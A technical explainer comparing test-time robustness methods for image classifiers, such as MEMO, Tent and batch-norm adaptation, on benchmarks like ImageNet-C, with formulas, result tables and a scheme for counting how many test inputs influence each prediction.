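# Comparing test-time robustness methods that observe different numbers of test points

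## What test-time robustness methods do and which test data they use

Test-time robustness methods use only unlabeled test inputs to improve a trained model's predictions on data that differ from its training data. For example, an image classifier trained on clear photographs makes many more mistakes on foggy or blurred ones, and these methods try to recover some of the lost accuracy while the classifier is in use. Some methods use only the image being classified. Others use a batch of images, every image that has arrived so far, or the whole test set.

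Published tables often list all of these side by side. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) tested several on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of artificially damaged photographs, with a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. The unaided network had an error score of 76.7 (lower is better). The paper's own method, also called MEMO, uses one image at a time and scored 69.9. Tent, an earlier method that keeps learning from each batch as the test proceeds, scored 54.4. The 15.5-point gap between them may show that Tent is the better method, or only that it had more images to learn from.

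### Distribution shift and the benchmarks

A distribution shift is a difference between the distributions that produced the training data and the test data. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) give the examples of X-ray images from a different machine and a self-driving car in a sandstorm. They study covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. For example, heavy snow changes how a bus looks in a photograph, but the correct label is still "bus". If $p_s$ is the training distribution and $p_t$ the test distribution, covariate shift means that $p_s(x) \neq p_t(x)$ while $p_s(y|x) = p_t(y|x)$.

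*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which is built from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It applies 15 types of corruption, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities each, giving 75 corrupted copies of the set. Evaluators normally run a method on one corruption type and severity at a time, so every image in a run has the same kind of damage. This suits methods that pool images, because they can learn much more about the effect of fog from 64 foggy images than from one.

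The usual score on ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For each corruption type $c$, the evaluator adds up the model's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the five severities $s$ and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older and weaker network:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mCE is the average of the 15 values, multiplied by 100. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and dividing by AlexNet's error keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. An mCE is not the percentage of images that a model gets wrong. In the results of Schneider and colleagues, the ResNet-50 with an mCE of 76.7 has an average accuracy of 39.2%, so it gets 60.8% of images wrong on average.

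Other papers report Tent's results on the same images using different metrics, so the scores are not directly comparable. The 54.4 above is an mCE. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, report 44.0 for the same method and type of network, which is a plain error rate over all five severities. Yu, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, report 43.8, which is an accuracy on the highest severity only, so it does not replicate the 44.0 despite being close to it.

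CIFAR-10-C contains the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 with the same corruptions applied. The images are 32 by 32 pixels and fall into ten classes. Papers usually report a plain error rate on it. Zhang and colleagues average the error over all five severities, while Wang and colleagues use only the highest.

Two other test sets contain no artificial damage. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of them, ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes: paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, toys and tattoos. A ResNet-50 misclassifies 63.9% of them, compared with 7.9% of ordinary photographs of the same classes. Because the styles are mixed, the images in a batch have less in common than those in a batch of foggy photographs.

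The images in ImageNet-A have even less in common. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded unmodified photographs from 200 classes and discarded every one that their ResNet-50 classifiers got right. This left 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, and the researchers kept 80 after further selection. The full set has 7,500 images. ResNet-50's baseline error of 100.0% on ImageNet-A therefore reflects how the researchers chose the images, and people still label about 90% of them correctly.

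### Batch normalization and entropy

Most of the methods below act on a network's batch normalization (BN) layers. Inside an image network, each layer produces a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly some pattern appears at each place in the image. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that centres and rescales each feature map:

$$y = \gamma \, \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

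Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the feature's mean and variance, $\epsilon$ is a small constant for numerical stability, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift. During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ over all images in the current batch and all positions in the map, so the network's output for one image depends on the other images in the batch.

After training, Ioffe and Szegedy replaced the batch values with fixed ones estimated from the training data, because they wanted the output to "depend only on the input, deterministically". Under distribution shift, the fixed values no longer match the data. Fog, for instance, changes the mean and variance of many features, so later layers receive numbers that are off-centre and on the wrong scale. Recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from test images can correct much of this, but if the new values come from a batch, the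 output for each image again depends on the other images in the batch.

The other common ingredient is the entropy of a prediction, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{y} p(y|x)\,\log p(y|x)$$

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class. With 1,000 classes, it reaches its maximum, about 6.9, when every class gets an equal share. Computing it requires no labels, so a method can use it as a training signal during testing. Wang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class version of CIFAR-10-C, predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often. But a model can still be confident in a wrong prediction, and lowering its entropy can make it more confident in that prediction.

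### The methods

All the methods start from a source model, the trained model before it has used any test input.

Test-time augmentation leaves that model unchanged. It makes $K$ altered copies $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_K$ of the test image, for example by cropping or flipping it, runs the model on each, and averages the results:

$$\bar{p}(y|x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y|\tilde{x}_k)$$

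The class with the highest average probability becomes the prediction. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, 2020) showed that averaging can turn many correct predictions into wrong ones even when overall accuracy rises.

Single-point BN adaptation changes only the means and variances in the BN layers. One test image gives a value at every position of each feature map, which is enough to estimate these statistics, though the estimate is noisy. Schneider and colleagues therefore combine it with the stored training statistics, which they weight as if they came from $N$ images, where $N$ is called the prior strength. With $N = 16$, adapting to one image lowered the ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 71.4.

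MEMO takes the average prediction from test-time augmentation and trains the model to make it more certain. Its loss is the entropy of that average:

$$\ell(\theta; x) = H\big(\bar{p}_\theta(\cdot|x)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. For each test image, MEMO makes the altered copies (64 of them in the ResNet-50 experiments), computes the loss, takes one gradient step on all the parameters, and then predicts the class of the original, unaltered image. The next image starts again from the source model.

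MEMO averages the predictions before computing the entropy, and this order matters. Suppose the model is certain that one copy shows a cat and that another shows a dog. Each prediction has zero entropy, so a loss that averaged the two entropies would be zero, leaving nothing to correct. The average prediction is half cat and half dog, with an entropy of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so MEMO's gradient step pushes the predictions for the two copies towards agreement. Zhang and colleagues also combine MEMO with single-point BN adaptation by default. That technique alone improves the result by 5.3 points, and the entropy step improves it by only another 1.5, to 69.9. When they let MEMO keep adapting from one image to the next in preliminary experiments, it tended to collapse, giving every image the same label with full confidence.

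BN adaptation on a batch works like the single-point version, but takes its means and variances from $n$ test images together. It uses no gradient step. Zhang and colleagues used 256 images and a prior strength of 256, which gave the test images and the training data equal weight, and reached 61.6 mCE.

Tent combines batch statistics with learning. It discards the stored means and variances, computes new ones from each batch of $B$ test images, and minimizes the average entropy of the predictions:

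$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x_i)\big)$$

Gradient steps change only the normalization layers' scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues explain that they use a batch because the loss for a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the class that is already most probable. That solution is harder to reach when many images share the same few parameters.

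Tent can be episodic, resetting to the source model after every batch, or online, keeping its updated scales and shifts so that the first batch still affects predictions on the last. The 54.4 mCE is from the online form.

### Four classes of method

It is useful to compare methods by which test inputs can influence a given prediction. A single-point method uses only the input it is classifying. MEMO is a single-point method even though it uses 64 copies, because they all come from one photograph. A batch method also uses the other inputs in the same batch but keeps nothing from earlier batches. A streaming method keeps information from earlier inputs, and a whole-set method uses all the test inputs before anyone scores its final predictions.

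A streaming method can use small batches, and it can carry forward information other than changed parameters. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) presents OriTTA, a method that can take images one at a time. It adapts the model as it goes and keeps one earlier image per predicted class in memory. This makes OriTTA a streaming method, but a results table that lists only "batch size 1" would group it with MEMO.

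Whole-set methods often train on the test images for several rounds. SHOT, for example, groups the test images by their features, uses the groups to guess labels, and trains on the guesses. Tent also has a whole-set form, in which Wang and colleagues updated the model on the test set and then ran the predictions again. This lowered the average error on ImageNet-C from 44.0% to 42.3%.

| Class | Test inputs that can affect a prediction | Examples |
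|---|---|---|
| Single-point | The input itself | Test-time augmentation, single-point BN adaptation, MEMO |
| Batch | All inputs in the same batch | BN adaptation on a batch, episodic Tent |
| Streaming | The current input or batch and earlier ones | Online Tent, OriTTA |
| Whole-set | Every input in the test set | SHOT, offline Tent, BN adaptation with statistics from the full set |

BN adaptation appears in three rows because its class depends on how the experimenter runs it. Schneider and colleagues proposed scoring models with 8 and with 50,000 images available for adaptation, in addition to the usual single image, because many applications have plenty of unlabelled images with similar corruptions.

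*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) divides the field a little differently, into methods that adapt to a whole test domain, to a single batch, or to a stream. It treats one image as a batch of size one. Yu and colleagues follow this scheme in their benchmark, so their "batch" group includes both MEMO, which used one image at a time, and methods that used 64. In the same group, a version of BN adaptation that mixes in the training statistics scored 24.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C with one image and 33.7% with 64.

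In these terms, the opening comparison is between a single-point method and a streaming one. Zhang and colleagues state that the protocols differ, and they shade the table rows for methods that need several images. They also ran episodic Tent, which uses the same loss and batches of 64 as online Tent but resets the model after each batch. It reached 64.7 mCE, so the reset removes about 10 of the 15.5 points between MEMO and online Tent. The other 5 are still between a method that sees one image and a method that sees 64. Episodic Tent even did worse than plain BN adaptation, which makes no gradient updates but used 256 images. The gap is therefore little evidence of whether MEMO's loss or Tent's is better.

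### "TTA", "online" and "episodic"

"TTA" means test-time adaptation in the surveys and benchmarks just described, but test-time augmentation in the MEMO paper and in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026). The latter studied medical image classification and found that averaging predictions over altered copies of an image often failed to help. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) use "TTAug" for augmentation in *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* to avoid confusion.

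"Online" often means that a method carries information forward from one batch to the next, as online Tent does. It can also mean only that the method makes predictions as the data arrive. The Tent paper, for example, describes plain BN adaptation as adapting online, although that method has no memory between batches. Batch size can also vary. *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (2025) distinguishes two online protocols, one with single images and one with mini-batches.

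The term "episodic" causes the most confusion, because it has two meanings that can put the same method in different classes. In the MEMO paper, it means resetting the model after every batch, which makes Tent a batch method. In *Tempora* (2026), a study of how time limits affect these methods, it means resetting the model between corruption types, so Tent can learn from all earlier batches with the same corruption and is a streaming method.

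## Why extra test points change accuracy

BN adaptation is the simplest case in which other test images improve a prediction. It takes no gradient steps, so extra images can affect the result only through the means and variances in the BN layers, which are estimated more accurately with more data.

### The mixing rule and its error

Schneider and colleagues mix the statistics stored from training with those of $n$ test images. For one feature, let $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ be the stored mean and variance, and $\hat\mu_t$ and $\hat\sigma_t^2$ the mean and variance measured on the test images. The BN layer then uses

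$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N\mu_s + n\,\hat\mu_t}{N+n}, \qquad \bar{\sigma}^2 = \frac{N\sigma_s^2 + n\,\hat\sigma_t^2}{N+n}$$

Setting the prior strength $N$ to 0 discards the training statistics, and a very large $N$ reproduces the unadapted model. The $n$ test images have a combined weight of $n/(N+n)$, which is 1/17 for one image with $N = 16$.

Ideally the layer would use $\mu_t$, the feature's true mean under the shift. The mixed mean misses it for two reasons: the training statistics pull it towards the old value, and $n$ images give only a noisy estimate of the new one. Suppose each image contributes one independent value with variance $\sigma_t^2$. The measured mean is then correct on average and has variance $\sigma_t^2/n$, so the expected squared error is

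$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar\mu - \mu_t)^2\big] = \underbrace{\frac{N^2(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2}{(N+n)^2}}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\frac{n\,\sigma_t^2}{(N+n)^2}}_{\text{sampling noise}}$$

The noise term is $\sigma_t^2/n$ multiplied by the square of the test images' weight.

The table below shows this calculation for a feature with variance 1 whose mean shifts by 1, with $N = 16$. The last column gives the mCE that Schneider and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C with the same $N$.

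| Test images $n$ | Weight of test images | Bias | Sampling noise | Total error | Measured mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 76.7 |
| 1 | 6% | 0.886 | 0.003 | 0.889 | 71.4 |
| 8 | 33% | 0.444 | 0.014 | 0.458 | 65.6 |
| 32 | 67% | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.125 | 63.4 |
| 64 | 80% | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 62.8 |
| 512 | 97% | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 62.3 |

Both columns fall quickly at first and then level off. With few images, nearly all the error in this example is bias, because $N = 16$ gives the test images little weight. Extra images help mainly by raising that weight.

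A smaller $N$ would reduce the bias but add more noise. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives the best value, $N = \sigma_t^2/(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2$, which is 1 in this example. The error is then $1/(n+1)$, or 0.5 with one image and about 0.015 with 64, so extra images still help even with the best $N$. The best $N$ is larger when the shift is smaller. If the mean moved by only a quarter of a standard deviation, it would be 16, which also worked best in practice with one image.

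The first image improves the measured score more than the formula suggests. It removes 11% of the squared error in the example but gives more than a third of the total gain in mCE. A likely reason is that a ResNet-50 has 53 BN layers, and a correction in an early layer also reduces the shift that reaches later ones.

An experiment in Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, suggests that the layers do interact in this way. The paper studied BN adaptation with $N = 0$ at about the same time as Schneider and colleagues. A small network that used test statistics only in its last BN layer did worse on CIFAR-10-C than the same network with no adaptation. Correcting only that layer could not make up for the errors that had built up in earlier layers.

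### What the Wasserstein bounds add

The formula above covers only the mean, but a BN layer also needs the variance. Schneider and colleagues therefore measure the error with the Wasserstein distance, which for two one-dimensional normal distributions is

$$W_2^2 = (\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$$

They prove that the expected squared distance between the mixed statistics and the true test statistics is at least

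$$L = \left(\sigma_t - \sqrt{\frac{N\sigma_s^2 + (n-1)\,\sigma_t^2}{N+n}}\right)^2 + \frac{N^2(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2}{(N+n)^2} + \frac{n\,\sigma_t^2}{(N+n)^2}$$

The first term is the error in the standard deviation, and the last two are the bias and noise from before. The upper bound adds a term for how much the estimated variance fluctuates from batch to batch.

The new term matters most when a method relies on very few images. In the example with $n = 1$ and $N = 0$, the variance of a single value is zero, so the standard deviation is off by 1, and the noise in the mean adds another 1. The total error is 2, twice that of the unadapted model. The measurements show a similar effect. With one image and $N = 1$, the ResNet-50's mCE rose to 117.8, much worse than the 76.7 it had without adaptation.

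The bounds rely on strong simplifications. They treat each image as one independent draw from a normal distribution, although a single image gives 12,544 values per feature in the first BN layer of a ResNet-50 and 49 in the last. They also treat each feature separately and leave out how layers affect one another. The best measured $N$ rose from 16 with one image to 128 with 64 images, whereas the formula for the mean gives the same best $N$ for any number of images.

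Schneider and colleagues relate distances to accuracy by assuming that classification error rises linearly with the Wasserstein distance. They found that this roughly holds on ImageNet-C within each family of corruptions. But the bounds don't account for the possibility that the features no longer distinguish the classes, in which case correct statistics help little.

### How many images are enough

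Schneider and colleagues chose $N$ separately for each batch size, using four extra corruption types that do not count towards the benchmark score. The ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 without adaptation to 71.4 with one image, 65.0 with eight, and 62.2 with the full set of 50,000. Eight images therefore gave 11.7 points of the 14.5-point reduction achieved with the full set.

Most of the remaining improvement was reached with 32 to 64 images. In the full grid of results, 32 images with $N = 64$ score 62.2, which equals the full-set score, and 64 images with $N = 128$ score 61.7. The second score is slightly better than the full-set score because the full-set run used $N = 0$, which leaves out the training statistics, and these were still useful.

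Without the training statistics ($N = 0$), small batches did much worse, and the model needed about eight images to match its unadapted score. A comparison between batch sizes therefore depends on how well the experimenter chose $N$ for each.

The gain also varies enough between models to change their ranking. Two of the ResNet-50s in the study differed only in how they were trained to resist corruptions. One used AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered images, and the other used both adversarial noise and stylized images. Without adaptation, the AugMix model was clearly worse, at 65.3 mCE against 60.7. With eight images, the two were about equal, at 55.4 and 55.3. With 4,096 images, the AugMix model was better, at 51.0 against 53.6.

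Nado and colleagues found a similar levelling-off. On the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, they measured the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. A batch of 100 images gave most of the benefit. On ImageNet-C, the benefit levelled off between 100 and 250 images.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) compared batches of 32, 128 and 512 images on six CIFAR-10-C corruptions. The accuracy of BN adaptation rose with each increase in batch size. Tent's did not, perhaps because it takes one gradient step per batch, so larger batches mean fewer steps over the same images.

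Very small batches are difficult for newer methods too. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests ROID, a method that adapts continuously, on CCC-Easy, a long stream of gradually changing corruptions. ROID reached 16.9% accuracy with batches of four but only 0.1% with batches of two, about the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. With the same reduction in batch size, the accuracy of the paper's own method fell from 25.6% to 6.5%.

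### Does the exact batch matter?

A batch's statistics might help because they describe the shift in general or because they fit the particular images in the batch. To separate these effects, Nado and colleagues took each corruption and severity, computed the statistics on the first batch of 500 images, and reused them for every later batch. Performance dropped only slightly, so most of the benefit comes from statistics that match the shift, even when they aren't computed from the image being classified.

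In this frozen version, a later image's prediction doesn't depend on the other images in its batch, but it does depend on 500 earlier test images. Schneider and colleagues report a similar result for a running average of the statistics. Even at a batch size of one, its score was close to the score with the full test set, because the average builds up over all the images seen so far.

### When extra images stop helping

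If a batch helps by revealing a shared shift, it should stop helping when its images have different shifts. Schneider and colleagues tested this by shuffling ImageNet-C's corruption types and severities together. BN adaptation then lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%, compared with a drop from 60.8% to 49.3% when it adapted to the full set for one corruption and severity at a time.

Adaptation can remove only the average shift, so every image keeps its own difference from that average. Adding images gives a more precise estimate of the average but leaves those differences in place. For example, suppose a feature's mean shifts by +1 in half of the images and by −1 in the other half. The batch mean is then 0, the same as in training, so adaptation corrects neither half, however large the batch. A batch from a single class has a related problem because, as Hwang and colleagues point out,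 its statistics largely describe that class instead of the shift.

Nado and colleagues got a more favourable result for BN adaptation, which still beat the stored statistics on calibration with 19 corruption types mixed together. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It can improve without the model getting more images right, so this result does not contradict the control experiment.

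Results on other test sets also depend on what the images have in common. The ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A rows below come from Nado and colleagues, and the others from Schneider and colleagues. Every row uses a ResNet-50 except ImageNet-A, which uses a DenseNet-121.

| Test set | Shift | Error without adaptation | Error with BN adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, one corruption at a time | The same for every image | 60.8% | 49.3% |
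| ImageNet-C, shuffled | Many corruptions mixed | 61.1% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys and other renditions | 63.8% | 59.9% |
| ObjectNet | Unusual viewpoints and backgrounds | 78.2% | 76.0% |
| ImageNet-V2 | Very little | 38.0% | 41.7% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs chosen because models fail on them | 98.2% | 98.1% |

ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of photographs collected to match the original ImageNet test set. Its feature statistics hardly differ from those of the training data, so estimating them from a test batch adds noise and removes almost no bias. Schneider and colleagues found that large batches brought the error back down to that of the unadapted model, but not below it.

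Mild corruptions can cause the same problem. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran BN adaptation with batches of 200 on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Average accuracy rose by 12.2 points, but accuracy fell in seven combinations. These included weak brightness changes, light fog and slight blur, on which the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate. At the highest severity, average accuracy rose from 56.5% to 79.6%.

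On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, a better estimate of the statistics does not solve the main problem, which Schneider and colleagues suggest is that the models have learned features that do not work well on these images. On ObjectNet, BN adaptation needed more than 64 images to help at all, and a ResNet-50 trained without batch normalization still did better, with an error of 70.8%.

ImageNet-R lies between these cases. Its images differ in style, but BN adaptation still helped once it had more than 32 of them. Batch size had almost no effect on another method, TACT, on the same test set. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) reports that TACT raised accuracy from 41.8% to 43.5% with batches of one, and to 43.6% with batches of 128. A method can be this insensitive to batch size and still use more than one test point, since OriTTA, for example, gathers its images one at a time.

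### Models that leave less to correct

Training on much more data can also remove the benefit of BN adaptation. Schneider and colleagues tested ResNeXt-101, a larger network of a similar type. When it was trained on ImageNet alone, adaptation improved its mCE from 66.6 to 56.7. When it was pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, it scored 51.7 without adaptation and 51.6 with it. Adaptation made a still larger version worse, raising its mCE from 45.7 to 47.3.

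Nado and colleagues also found that adaptation worsened the performance of a model pre-trained on 300 million images. They suggest that such a large collection already contains many images like the corrupted ones, in which case the stored statistics would work better than an estimate from one test batch.

Some networks have no batch statistics to replace. Group normalization, for example, computes means and variances over groups of features within a single image, so other images cannot affect them. A ResNet-50 with group normalization scored 72.4 mCE, and one trained with Fixup, which uses no normalization layers, scored 72.0. Both did better than the ordinary ResNet-50 (76.7) but worse than the adapted one (62.2). Schneider and colleagues think the shift still affects these networks but is harder to correct because it no longer shows up in a few stored statistics.

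### Transformers

The 2020 results of Schneider and colleagues and of Nado and colleagues come mostly from convolutional networks with BN layers. Many newer studies use vision transformers, which normally have layer normalization instead. Layer normalization computes its statistics within a single input, so a larger batch does not change them. Other test images can still affect accuracy if a method uses them in a gradient step or some other estimate.

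Recent studies disagree about how much batch size matters when Tent runs on a transformer. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (Wang et al.) tested Tent with ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, on the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-100-C. The unadapted model had an error of 41.9%. Tent raised this to 44.2% with batches of 16 and to 62.7% with single images. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) found that Tent's results stayed stable at small batch sizes on a transformer and on a ResNet-50 with group normalization, but became much worse below a batch size of eight on a ResNet-50 with BN layers.

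Gradient step size may explain part of the disagreement. A run on single images makes 16 times as many updates as one with batches of 16, so a step size that suits the larger batches can be far too large for single images. This effect of batch size comes from the learning process and doesn't involve the normalization statistics.

But a transformer can also benefit from other images in much the same way as a network with BN layers. Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, leave the network unchanged up to its last layer, which turns a list of numbers describing the image, called an embedding, into class scores. They keep a running average $\tilde\mu$ of the embeddings of the test images and subtract it from each new embedding $h(\tilde x)$ before classification:

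$$h(\tilde x) - \tilde\mu$$

One batch of 64 images was enough to raise ViT-Base's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.6% to 59.2%, with no gradient steps.

The researchers also checked how much of the shift the images had in common by comparing embeddings of clean photographs with embeddings of the same photographs under heavy Gaussian noise. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. The average similarity was −0.44. Subtracting one common shift from all the noisy embeddings raised it to 0.51, and also subtracting a separate shift for each class raised it to 0.64. Most of the improvement therefore came from a shift shared by all classes, which may explain why adapting to images from one class also improved accuracy on the other 999.

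NEO also shows why a single image may not be enough. Under its published update rule, when images arrive one at a time, the average embedding at the first image is just that image's own embedding. Subtracting the average therefore leaves zero, and the prediction doesn't depend on the image. Later images avoid this problem because the average then includes other images.

In both kinds of network, a batch helps because it contains information about a shift that its members share. How much it helps depends on the benchmark as well as the method. For example, BN adaptation loses most of its advantage on ImageNet-C when the same corruptions arrive mixed together.

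## Counting the test points behind each prediction

The first step in a comparison is to list, for every prediction, the test inputs that could have changed it. The number of observed test points is the length of this list, which is at least 1 because it includes the input being classified.

### Definition and formulas

Suppose a method receives the test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_M$ in order and outputs class probabilities $p_i$ for $x_i$. The observed set for that prediction is

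$$O_i = \{i\} \cup \{\,j \neq i : \text{replacing } x_j \text{ with some other input would change } p_i\,\}$$

and the number of observed test points is its size, $|O_i|$. Everything apart from $x_j$ stays the same, including the source model, the order of the inputs and the random seed. Training images and altered copies of $x_i$ add nothing to the set.

The set has one member for a single-point method, $B$ for a batch method and $M$ for a whole-set method. For a streaming method, a prediction in the $k$-th batch can depend on that batch and on the $k-1$ batches before it, which makes $kB$ inputs. The average over $M/B$ equal batches is

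$$\frac{B}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M/B} kB = \frac{M+B}{2}$$

The table below applies this to one ImageNet-C run of 50,000 images, all with the same corruption and severity. The batch sizes come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Method | Class | Observed test points per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| MEMO | Single-point | 1 |
| Episodic Tent, batches of 64 | Batch | 64 |
| BN adaptation, batches of 256 | Batch | 256 |
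| Online Tent, batches of 64 | Streaming | 64 to 50,000, about 25,000 on average |
| BN adaptation with full-set statistics | Whole-set | 50,000 |

Neither 64 nor 256 divides 50,000 evenly, so the last batch is smaller: 16 images for Tent and 80 for BN adaptation.

The streaming formula assumes that every image in the current batch can affect the prediction, which is true when BN layers compute statistics over the batch. In a network without batch statistics, a method that predicts before it updates uses only the earlier batches and the image itself, or $(k-1)B+1$ inputs. This hardly changes the average, but each prediction in the first batch then uses one test point instead of 64.

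For a method that resets between parts of a test, $M$ is the length of the stream between resets. Hwang and colleagues ran every method on single images, both with a reset after each corruption and with no reset across all 15. The average count is about 25,000 with resets and 375,000 without. The longer stream has 750,000 separate inputs because each of the 50,000 photographs appears under 15 corruptions. On a ResNet-50 with group normalization, Tent's accuracy fell from 24.1% with resets to 1.3% without them, so accuracy can be much lower when the count is larger.

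Methods in the same "online" evaluation can also observe different numbers of test points. In *Batch-Conditioned Semantic Anchors for Robust Transductive Adaptation of Vision--Language Models* (2026), some methods carry information forward from earlier batches, while others treat each batch independently and so observe only its $B$ test points.

### Early and late predictions

Online Tent's average of about 25,000 images per prediction applies only near the middle of the run. Its first 64 predictions each use 64 images, the same number as episodic Tent's, and its last ones use all 50,000. A single score for the run combines all these predictions. For someone who plans to classify a few hundred images and then reset the model, accuracy at the start of the stream is more relevant, because those predictions use a similar number of images.

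Average accuracy over a test run can obscure a large decline during the run. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an example with CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the classes. The researchers adapted CLIP with TPT, which adjusts the text description, or prompt, for each image and normally resets it afterwards. When they removed the resets on ImageNet-A, accuracy was 50.6% on the first 500 images, 17.4% on the third 500 and 3.3% on the last 500. The average over the run was about 12%, far below the accuracy at the start and well above the accuracy at the end.

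A results table can show this by listing, for each part of the stream, the accuracy and the average number of test points behind each prediction. In the TPT run, that average is about 250 for the first 500 predictions and 7,250 for the last 500.

### Memories, caches and moving averages

A streaming method rarely keeps all the information it has received. TDA, another method for CLIP, leaves the model unchanged and stores features of earlier test images in two caches. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives its class scores for a new image with features $f$ as

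$$s = fW + A(fQ_p^\top)\,\hat L_p - A(fQ_n^\top)\,\hat L_n$$

The first term is CLIP's own score, where $W$ holds the embeddings of the class names. $Q_p$ contains features of earlier images that CLIP classified with high confidence, and $\hat L_p$ contains the labels it predicted for them. The function $A$ gives more weight to stored images that resemble the new one, so the second term raises the scores of their classes. The last term uses images that CLIP classified with lower confidence to reduce the scores of classes the new image probably does not belong to.

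In Huang and colleagues' settings, one of TDA's caches holds at most three images per class and the other at most two. On EuroSAT, a set of 8,100 satellite images in ten classes, the caches therefore hold at most 50 images. The formal count for a prediction near the end of the stream is still about 8,100, because replacing an image that TDA rejected with one it would have stored could change later predictions. Both numbers are useful because the count is how many images the method could choose from, while the cache size is how many it kept.

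Memory use is a poor guide to how many test points influence a prediction. *ETTA* (Dastmalchi, An and Cheraghian, 2025) replaces a limited cache with running embeddings that it updates with every test image. These embeddings take little memory but retain information from every image. Similarly, OriTTA's parameter updates carry information from images that are no longer in its memory.

A moving average includes every image seen so far but gradually reduces each one's weight. If each new image gets weight $\eta$ and the old average gets $1-\eta$, an image from $k$ updates ago has weight $\eta(1-\eta)^k$. With $\eta = 0.01$, this weight halves every 69 updates, and the average is about as noisy as a plain average of 199 independent images, however long the stream is. A method that relies on such an average can observe 50,000 test points and still depend almost entirely on the last few hundred.

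### A test for dependence on other inputs

Papers do not always make clear what a method carries forward, but an evaluator can check by experiment:

1. Run the method twice on the same stream with the same random seed, and record the class probabilities for one chosen input. Any difference between the runs is numerical noise.
2. Replace one other test input and run the method again.
3. Check whether the probabilities for the chosen input changed by more than the noise.
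4. Repeat with replacements in the same batch, an earlier batch and a later batch.

The results identify the class of the method:

| Class | Same batch replaced | Earlier batch replaced | Later batch replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point | No change | No change | No change |
| Batch | Change | No change | No change |
| Streaming | Change | Change | No change |
| Whole-set | Change | Change | Change |

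Removing an input also works, but unlike replacement, it moves all later inputs forward one place and so changes which images share a batch. The evaluator should compare probabilities rather than predicted classes, because a small change in the probabilities often leaves the predicted class the same.

Random augmentation can produce a false positive. If a method draws all its random crops from one generator, removing an image changes the crops of every later image, even though no information passes between the images. Giving each image its own seed prevents this.

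This check can also produce a false negative, because TDA may reject both the original image and its replacement, leaving the prediction unchanged. It therefore helps to try several replacements, including a clear photograph that the model classifies with high confidence. Any change proves that the prediction depends on the other input, but the prediction may still depend on that input even if a few trials show no change.

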